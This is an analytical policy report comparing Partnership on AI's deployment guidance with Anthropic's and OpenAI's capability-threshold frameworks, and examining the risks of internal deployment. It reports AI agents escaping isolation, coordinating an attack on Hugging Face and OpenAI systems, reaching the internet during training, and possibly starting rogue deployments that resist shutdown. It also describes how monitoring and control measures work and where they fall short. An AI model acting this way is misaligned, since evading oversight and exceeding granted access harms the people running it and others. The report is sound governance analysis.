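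Under the guidance, providers, hosts and app developers should each set up a reporting channel, so a woman who finds fake nudes of herself online might have three places to complain to and no way of knowing which model or host was involved. Srikumar and colleagues call communication between these actors essential but don't make anyone responsible for passing a complaint to the organisation that can act on it.

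PAI could have reduced the overlap by assigning some duties according to what an organisation does with a model. Srikumar and colleagues point out that a host that runs models can monitor their use much as an app developer can. By that reasoning, anyone who runs a model for other people should monitor its use, whether they are the provider, a host or an app developer. This rule wouldn't cover people who run models on their own computers, for whom the provider's precautions before release matter most.

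## How does the guidance differ from developers' capability thresholds?

PAI's 2024 revisions gave more organisations a part in safety, but each still has to decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to release. Several leading developers have tried to settle that question in advance by publishing frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which base a company's duties on what its model can do. PAI's guidance instead bases them on how the model compares with other models and how the company releases it.

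### The order of events

Anthropic's framework came slightly before PAI's guidance, and the other frameworks came later. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework to 19 September 2023, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates OpenAI's to December 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
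| 24 October 2023 | PAI releases its guidance for comment |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make commitments at the AI summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework |

At Seoul, the companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. After that, many large developers were publicly committed to having thresholds, while PAI's guidance had no signatories.

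PAI's working group, which included someone from Anthropic, met through the summer of 2023, so the guidance and Anthropic's policy took shape at about the same time. The guidance could have been a forerunner only of the later frameworks.

### How a threshold works

A company that uses capability thresholds goes through four steps:

1. It names a danger, such as cyberattacks.
2. It describes a level of ability at which that danger would become severe.
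3. It tests whether a model has reached the level.
4. If the model has, the company applies the safeguards it has specified for that level, or stops until it can.

OpenAI went through all four with Astra, which it released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

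OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of Critical for cyberattacks. A model qualifies if it can find unknown security holes in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security holes into exploits. The model might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious holes that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two holes that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to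 run commands on the computer, and it turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

By 7 August, OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical. It began to monitor all use of the model with tools without waiting to be sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That summer OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It did both partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face.

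On 3 September OpenAI released Astra widely, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The public therefore got access to a model at the highest level less than four weeks after OpenAI first suspected it had reached that level. A threshold of this kind requires checks before release but does not prohibit it.

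The framework also defines the danger much more exactly than the safeguards. It sets no number for "sufficiently minimized," and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters behind these refusals, so the remaining 8.5% isn't the share of attacks that would succeed.

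### The thresholds now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. It took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons that could kill on a catastrophic scale | Keep or improve its present filters, vetting of trusted users, red teaming and security |
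| New chemical or biological weapons | AI can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying routes |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Widely trusted AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
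| Automated research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of its models' alignment, and reports that outsiders review |

For each threshold, Anthropic also recommends what the whole industry should do. Some of these recommendations are very demanding. For example, once AI can automate research, developers should be able to make a strong argument that even insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

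Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and misaligned systems. It doesn't promise this for new weapons or automated research, and says of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

This is a large retreat from the original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic at first committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

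Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. That may well be true, but Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to.

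Anthropic kept a narrower version of the commitment. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic has also made smaller changes. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons, saying this would make the threshold track the danger better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to both that threshold and the one for automated research. Some revisions added oversight. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for an outside review.

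OpenAI made its own major revision in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for sufficiently minimising a risk. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is a milder form of Anthropic's later argument. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework, but it still used the existing definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped its controls by stage (research, internal use and external use), which is closer to PAI's structure than a list of thresholds is.

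### Five differences

| | PAI's guidance | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model's type and how the company releases it | A stated ability, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress | A stated ability at the High or Critical level |
| Measurement | The company chooses its tests; no pass marks | The company weighs tests and other evidence, then publishes its reasoning | Benchmarks and expert assessments, which company leaders judge |
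| Security | Comprehensive cybersecurity standards for Advanced and Frontier models with Restricted access | At least ASL-3 controls, with a plan to do more if AI automates research | Stricter isolation for work on models that may be Critical |
| Stopping | The company defines when not to release, and when to restrict, suspend or retire a model | A firm promise to delay only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead | No deployment at High without sufficient safeguards, which Critical models also need during development |
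| Range of harms | Sixteen risks, from weapons to bias, plus duties on wages, jobs and the environment | Catastrophic risks | Severe harm, including from cyberattacks and biological weapons |

The most important difference is what triggers a developer's duties, because that determines who has to act. PAI defines its Frontier class relative to the state of the art, so a company can lose the duties that come with it without changing its model. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons instead compares a team that has the model with a team in a world where, for example, the best available AI is from 2023, so better models from other companies can't raise the threshold.

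Anthropic's promise to delay is more like PAI's approach. PAI is most cautious about models ahead of all others, and Anthropic's commitment is firmest when its own models are ahead. Either duty can lapse when a rival catches up, even though the leading model is as dangerous as before. But PAI is cautious because it worries that people know too little about a new kind of model, while Anthropic made its commitment because it thinks a leader is in a position to wait.

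The developers' frameworks base security requirements on the kind of attacker expected. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. It wants even well-resourced attackers to be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. PAI's minimum for a Frontier model behind an API is the same comprehensive cybersecurity standards and tests that it suggests for an Advanced one. A company following PAI's guidance alone wouldn't know whether it had to keep out amateur hackers or a foreign intelligence service.

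Developers assess their own models against their capability thresholds, which makes the thresholds more like PAI's guidance than they appear. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

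Partnership on AI (PAI) apparently uses the word "thresholds" only for severe risks to jobs, where it asks companies to set "clear thresholds" for disclosure. For restricting, suspending or retiring a model, it asks for "criteria". A company could make these specific enough to serve as thresholds, but PAI doesn't suggest what level of danger should trigger any of these steps. The guidance therefore has explicit thresholds for unemployment but not for biological weapons, while the reverse is true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

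### A lagging model and a leading one

Two hypothetical models show how much the guidance and developers' capability thresholds can differ. The first is a year behind the best model, but gives real help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known biological weapon. The second outperforms every rival at ordinary tasks such as translation, summarization and image editing, and shows no dangerous capabilities in any test. Both developers want to publish the weights.

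| | Lagging model that helps with biological weapons | Leading model without dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| PAI's guidance | Advanced: accepts open release if the provider takes precautions | Frontier: advises restricted access at first |
| Capability thresholds | Require safeguards that open release would defeat | Give no reason to withhold the weights |

The lagging model falls in Partnership on AI's (PAI's) Advanced class because it doesn't improve on the state of the art and could help with biological attacks. Its provider should test and red-team it, build in safety features that users can't easily remove, and have a rule about when not to release a model. A conscientious provider would probably discover the danger and keep the weights private, but PAI doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is too much.

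Under Anthropic's policy, the same model meets the threshold for known weapons. The planned protections include filters on what people ask and what the model answers, as well as precautions against theft of the weights. The company could keep these protections if it offered the model through an API, but not if it published the weights. It couldn't filter requests to a model running on other people's computers, and protecting the weights from theft would be pointless once they were public.

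PAI recommends waiting to release the leading model's weights even though nobody has found anything wrong with the model. Developers' capability thresholds don't apply to it, so under a threshold policy the company could publish the weights at once. The company might still prefer to sell access, since a threshold policy allows it to be more careful than the policy requires.

In October 2023, a model's lead over its rivals was a reasonable proxy for its danger. Few people thought existing models could do much to help build a weapon, so a really dangerous model would have to be more advanced. In July 2024, NTIA still found that no model offered more help with such weapons than the internet did. By 2026, government testers and Epoch AI had found strong cyber abilities in open models that were only months behind the best closed ones. PAI's caution now doesn't cover many models that a capability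 threshold would.

A general-purpose model that is far better than all others at programming will usually also be better at finding security holes. The most advanced models therefore now tend to be treated with caution under both the guidance and developers' capability thresholds, and the two approaches differ mainly in how they treat models some way behind.

PAI's recommendation to restrict access to the leading model is still defensible. A model that passes every test for dangerous abilities may have some that the testers didn't know to look for. Restricted access gives the company time to learn how customers use the model. A threshold policy provides no comparable protection unless the company deliberately leaves a margin for error.

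Developers can also make exceptions to their thresholds for models that lag behind others. Anthropic's policy allows the company to argue that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both its board and the trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must describe how the comparison affected its reasoning. DeepSeek's policy has elements of both approaches, with a comparison to the strongest open model and fixed "red lines".

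### Common ground, and what the frameworks leave out

A company that followed PAI's guidelines for a Frontier model offered through an API would already do much of what developers' threshold frameworks involve. PAI's minimum includes tests for "dangerous capabilities", with persuasion as its example. Under a threshold, the company also decides before testing what result would require action.

Both approaches also include outside evaluation. PAI wants external researchers to test the model itself before deployment, while Anthropic's external reviewers assess its risk report. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether its redactions are reasonable. Anthropic must get a review if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information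 readers would need to judge the risk. It has also commissioned reviews when neither condition applied. PAI's evaluation starts earlier, but Anthropic's reviewers see more of the company's reasoning.

OpenAI's limited first release of Astra's cyber abilities resembles the staged deployment that PAI recommends, but it was narrower because OpenAI restricted one set of uses rather than the whole model.

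The guidance and developers' thresholds overlap less closely on safety cases. PAI recommends a safety case before development but doesn't make it part of the minimum. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry now call for a "strong argument" at each threshold instead of fixed safety levels, which gives developers more freedom in how they show that a model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. OpenAI is working on a framework that would codify its early guidelines for safety cases in training.

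Most developers' frameworks leave out much of what PAI covers. They have no rule on data workers' wages, no measurement of carbon emissions, and nothing like PAI's human rights assessment, which is supposed to follow the United Nations' principles for business and pay attention to vulnerable communities. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns in its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. There is a good case for this, because a short policy about a few disasters is easier to enforce than one that also covers electricity use, and a company that treats 22 guidelines as equally important may neglect the few that could prevent mass deaths.

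Capability thresholds do little for the people who bear the ordinary harms of AI. Someone paid less than a living wage to label violent images is no better off if the resulting model can't be used to build a bomb. PAI's guidance at least includes recommendations for that person's employer.

### Did PAI influence the frameworks?

There is no good evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used PAI's guidance when they wrote their own frameworks. The guidance came out first, and people from all three companies sat in PAI's working group, but this shows only that the companies knew about PAI's ideas.

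The similarities have other explanations. Twelve model providers described their existing practices at PAI's first workshop, so PAI could have taken ideas from the companies. Anthropic's policy, published before the later frameworks, is a closer model for them because it had thresholds and the guidance didn't. The British government published an account of emerging safety practices in October 2023, and governments secured the commitments at Seoul.

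PAI recommended safety cases for the development stage long before OpenAI did, but this is limited evidence that PAI influenced OpenAI, which refers to other industries that already used the method. More convincing evidence would be a framework that cited PAI, testimony from someone who drafted one, or the adoption of a distinctive PAI idea such as the pre-systems card.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those firms then become much more interested in the practice. He is an interested party, and his account is about safety practices in general. PAI has not offered even this much evidence that its guidance affected the frameworks. The ten or so endorsements it reported show approval of the guidance but don't show what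 any company changed.

### Problems with thresholds

Thresholds have not held up especially well either, partly because capabilities are hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automated research then in force. But it said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

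The current version of that threshold has a numerical test, but doubt remains. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for ninefold growth overall. Twice the normal progress would mean fitting two such years into one, or 81-fold growth. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase.

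Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a doubling. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of the report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times instead of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The danger is nearly the same at 1.97 as at 2. A sharp threshold is useful for making a company act, but when the evidence is this close, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on who interprets the evidence.

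On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner quotes its explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows this, which is sensible because measurements of finished models only show how fast research was going some time ago. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

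Harm can also come from models below the top level. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, and it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so hadn't been monitoring it. A framework that reserves the strictest precautions for models past a threshold depends on the company correctly judging which models have passed it. PAI's broader approach has an advantage here in principle, since it asks for internal evaluation and security work on nearly every model, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack.

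Another objection is that companies can rewrite their thresholds just when these start to restrict them. OpenAI announced its plan to revise the framework eleven days after it decided that Astra might be Critical. The timing looks bad, although the changes OpenAI described that day were mostly stricter controls. Anthropic's revisions deserve more suspicion, because it withdrew a promise to pause. But people could see what it had withdrawn, because the promise was definite and Anthropic publishes its old versions and marks many of the changes. PAI's minimums are often too general for anyone to show that a company has abandoned them.

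Competition is the hardest problem for a company to solve through its own policy. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. The first version of Anthropic's policy would have required this kind of step in some circumstances. Amodei presents the company's recent measures as voluntary, so the company can end them when it chooses. He now wants legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

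## How well does the guidance cover models used only inside a company?

Companies often use a new model themselves well before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). PAI's form classifies such a model as Closed Development, which comes with five guidelines if the model is Advanced and eight if it is Frontier. If the company offered the same model through an API, 19 guidelines would apply to an Advanced model and 22 to a Frontier one.

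The difference rests on an assumption that a model becomes risky mainly when the public can use it. PAI doesn't defend this assumption at length, but its appeal is clear. Fraudsters can't misuse a model they can't access, and a biased answer does little harm if only an engineer looking for bias reads it. Most foundation models in 2023 also just produced text or pictures on request, so a model used only inside a company had few ways to affect anyone outside it. Lawmakers have mostly made the same assumption. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies have to disclose very little about internal use, and most of their duties begin when they release a system.

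### What the Closed column leaves out

For a closed Frontier model, Partnership on AI adds guidelines on responsible iteration, red teaming and environmental impacts to the five that apply everywhere, and leaves out the other fourteen. Some of these would be pointless, such as documentation for outside developers who have no access to the model. But a company could apply others to its own staff and systems, including monitoring, incident reporting, external evaluation, safeguards against unsafe uses, and rules for suspending or retiring a model.

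PAI places monitoring and incident reporting in the post-deployment stage, which a model in Closed Development never reaches. This is probably why the guidance for these models omits both. A company's engineers could use a model every day for a year without deploying it in PAI's sense.

The form may also put internal agents in too low a class. One of the Frontier questions is whether the provider lets the model execute commands or act in the world "through released interfaces or applications". A company that hasn't released anything can answer no, even if the model runs commands on the company's own servers. Unless another question makes it Frontier, the agent is classed as Advanced, and neither responsible iteration nor red teaming applies to it as a guideline.

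### Two versions for closed frontier models

PAI's web form and its November 2024 checklist both have eight guidelines for Frontier × Closed with nearly the same headings, but the practices listed under them differ quite a lot.

| Subject | Web form | November 2024 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for risks | Test for new risks | Also study what happens when people put the model to unexpected uses |
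| Responsible iteration | Start small, test, deal with the risks | Also forecast abilities first, and try the model in limited settings before full deployment |
| Security | No security practices; the pre-systems card's text appears here by mistake | Cybersecurity standards from the start, tests for weaknesses, a procedure for fixing them |
| Pre-systems card | Minimum, under the wrong heading | None |
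| Safety case for development | Recommended, under the wrong heading | None |
| Red teaming by independent experts | Recommended | Minimum |
| Environmental impacts | Monitor those of development | Monitor and report those of development and deployment |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | None | None |

The checklist is the better of the two on most of these subjects, but it no longer includes the pre-systems card and, with it, the safety case. PAI kept both in the checklist for Frontier models offered through an API. Models used only inside a company need them more, because outsiders may never see those models, but will eventually be able to test the ones a company sells.

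It is hard to tell how much of the stricter wording Partnership on AI intended, because it seems to have adapted the closed checklist from the one for Restricted access and left in the wrong release description and other text that doesn't fit. The closed checklist mentions "guidance below on public reporting" but contains no such guidance. It also recommends giving developers who build on the model tools for measuring environmental impact, although a closed model has no such developers outside the company.

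### What "closed" means

Partnership on AI broadened "closed" to cover models inside public products, a practice it called "internal deployment" and said might become more common. Stix and colleagues use the term differently, to mean making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. One of their examples is a system that Meta's own programmers used to generate code for Instagram and Facebook.

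PAI's eight guidelines suit a company that is privately testing a model. They are a poor fit for a model in a public product, because its users could be harmed by bias or errors and would need somewhere to report them. They are also a poor fit when a company's staff rely on a model for real work, because the model may then have access to systems that testers would keep it away from.

### Risks that don't depend on release

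A model that only staff use is still worth stealing. Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, name foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. They also warn that a rogue employee could tamper with the training of the next model so that later versions stay loyal to him. PAI's guidance handles theft better than it handles other internal risks, at least for readers who don't rely on the web form's Frontier × Closed page.

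Stix and colleagues focus on what the models themselves might do. A company can start using a model before finishing its safety training. Its researchers may also use "helpful-only" models, which companies keep from the public because they never refuse a request. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so a company faces some internal pressure to weaken them, and a failure that no customer sees does less damage to its reputation.

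Internal agents may also have far wider permissions than a customer's chatbot. They might be able to change the company's code, its training data or even the systems meant to oversee them. Engineers usually review AI-written code, but Stix and colleagues expect agents to write it faster than people can check it. The researchers worry most about an agent that secretly pursues its own goals and gathers access and computing power while it does research for the company.

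Using models for AI research adds a further problem. A company that went from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could pull far ahead of its rivals, and would then have less reason to sell them its best model. Outsiders might not notice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that when a public product goes wrong, people complain and companies often improve it. Internal use produces no such feedback, although it helps determine what the company's later public models can do.

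In April 2025 much of this was conjecture, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged there was no public evidence about the permissions internal agents had. Some evidence came a year later in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at the agents' abilities, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

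METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. It expected the problem to get substantially worse within months. METR acknowledges that any company could have dropped out without the public hearing of it, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was hard to defend and not very relevant. These limits make the report more likely to be too favorable to the companies than too critical.

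### OpenAI's unreleased agents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' skill at cyberattacks, the models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities and hadn't told them to target Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it among themselves. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

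That model was in Closed Development. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size wouldn't have made it Frontier. It may well have counted as Advanced, in which case five guidelines would apply. One of the five is internal evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing when the agents broke out. PAI treats evaluation only as a precaution, but testing a model for a dangerous ability means letting it use that ability, so the test needs precautions too.

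Monitoring is the most obvious example. OpenAI disclosed in August that its monitoring had not covered every internal run in which models used tools. It then extended the system and set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity.

On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. Stopping the work still took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The agent did far less in September than the agents had done in July, so comparing the two incidents can't show how much harm monitoring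 prevents, but it does show that a company can catch this kind of behaviour quickly if it is watching.

### Review before staff use

Under the three-stage scheme OpenAI published in November 2026, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. PAI's guidance has only one category for the first two stages.

| OpenAI's stage | How people use the model | Main protections | Guidelines for a Frontier model on PAI's form |
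|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | 8 (Closed) |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's own good behaviour, filters, monitoring | 8 (Closed) |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | The model's own good behaviour, filters, investigation of misuse afterwards | 22 (Restricted, if through an API) |

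Moving a model to staff use matters because it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before staff use begins, it tests whether the model tends to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. On PAI's form, the model would stay in the same cell throughout, so the form would not prompt the company to do any of this.

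OpenAI isolates models most strictly during research, when the fewest people can use them. According to 日本時事新聞, it does this because the models haven't finished their safety training and because training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. Another reason is that researchers sometimes use the models in larger groups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

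This nearly reverses PAI's assumption, though OpenAI still treats public release as risky. It runs more tests before release, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and prepares for users who want the model to do harm. PAI was right that wider access increases the risk of misuse, but it was wrong to use access as a measure of risk in general, because a model's own behaviour may be most dangerous before anyone outside the company has seen it.

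OpenAI carries out its own reviews, which is an obvious weakness, but there is some outside scrutiny. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. None of PAI's Closed cells includes a guideline on external evaluation. Legal duties may do little to fill the gap, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with American and European rules, applies to internal models only "in some cases".

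### What the guidance does cover

PAI's guidance covers internal use better than its missing guidelines suggest. Scanning for risks, security testing and responsible iteration all apply before a release, and red teaming applies throughout the development of closed Frontier models. A company that followed the 2024 checklist carefully would forecast a model's skill at cyberattacks, test a smaller version first and look for weaknesses in its own systems. Those steps might have exposed some of what went wrong at OpenAI in July. The risk management guideline also covers "responsible development", so a company could use it to write rules for its own staff.

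The main problem is timing. PAI calls for internal evaluation "prior to release", which sets no deadline for a company that never releases the model. The company could let its staff and agents use the model for months, evaluate it afterwards and still say it had followed the guideline. Testing the model before use also can't replace monitoring, because tests only cover situations that somebody thought of. OpenAI already had controls to isolate its models in July.

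PAI could fix much of this by counting staff use as a deployment and extending guidelines it has already written. Its monitoring practices for Frontier models behind an API include looking for "risks from combining the model with others", which would suit teams of agents better than it suits most customers. The guidance also includes the option of suspending a model, which is close to what OpenAI did in September. Stix and colleagues also propose a system card that a company would write before internal deployment and share with selected staff and government agencies. This card would come after PAI's pre-systems card, when there is a finished model to describe, but early enough to affect what the company lets the model do.

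PAI's form covers one model at a time, when it is released, and this is harder to change. METR assessed whole companies and designed its exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not anyone had released a model.

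## Do developers follow the guidance?

There is very little evidence that any company has announced that it has adopted PAI's guidance. A company might still do what PAI recommends for reasons of its own, which is easier to study because two groups of researchers regularly score AI companies on practices that overlap with PAI's guidelines.

### Evidence of adoption

The guidance has no signatories, so there is no list of adopters to check. Developers can read the guidelines by choosing their model type in a web form, which also leaves no public record of who used it.

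The OECD's catalogue of AI tools invites organisations to describe how they have used each tool. The entry for Partnership on AI's guidance had no such descriptions in June 2026, more than two and a half years after the guidance came out. This is weak evidence, since companies have little reason to tell the OECD that they used the guidance. But open adoption would be easy to recognise. For example, a company could state in its system card which of the guidance's cells its model falls into, then go through the guidelines in order and explain any it had skipped.

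Neither of the two indexes has an indicator about PAI's guidance, out of 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and 100 in the other. The *AI Safety Index* does have indicators for signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for the Seoul commitments and for reporting to the G7, a group of rich democracies.

### Two ways of scoring companies

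*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information about how they build, test and distribute their main model. The researchers contacted 23 companies, seven of which submitted reports on themselves, and gathered public information on six others. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

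The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June, including five companies' answers to a questionnaire. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so the grades depend more on judgement than the transparency scores do. The grades also reflect the institute's own views, since the indicators include whether a company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

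| Company | Staff in PAI's working group? | Transparency score, 2023 | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | – | 95 | – |
| Writer | No | – | 72 | – |
| AI21 Labs | No | 25 | 66 | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | 36 | 46 | C+ |
| Google | Yes | 40 | 41 | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Amazon | No | 12 | 39 | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | 48 | 35 | C |
| DeepSeek | No | – | 32 | F |
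| Meta | Yes | 54 | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | No | – | 26 | D- |
| Mistral | No | – | 18 | F |
| Midjourney | No | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | No | – | 14 | F |
| Z.ai | No | – | – | D- |

Among the companies scored in the transparency index, the five that had staff in PAI's working group average about 50, and the other eight about 35. Most of that gap is due to IBM, since the remaining four in the group average 38. Apple and Microsoft, which also had staff in the group, declined to take part in the index. Helping to draft the guidance seems to have made little difference to companies' transparency, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

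A more likely explanation for IBM's score is that the company sells mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so want to know how the developer made it. Writer and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to businesses, and they came second and third although neither had anyone in the working group.

### Five practices that outsiders can look for

All 13 companies in the transparency index offer their main models openly or through an API, and by PAI's examples most of these models would be Advanced. PAI's minimum for such models includes a "key ingredient list", external evaluation, incident reporting, environmental disclosure and fair pay for data workers. For some of these, Wan and colleagues give a count of the companies that disclosed the relevant information:

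| Information | Companies that disclosed it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
| Amount of training data | 5 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer) |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
| Any key information on environmental impact | 3 (IBM, Meta, Writer) |

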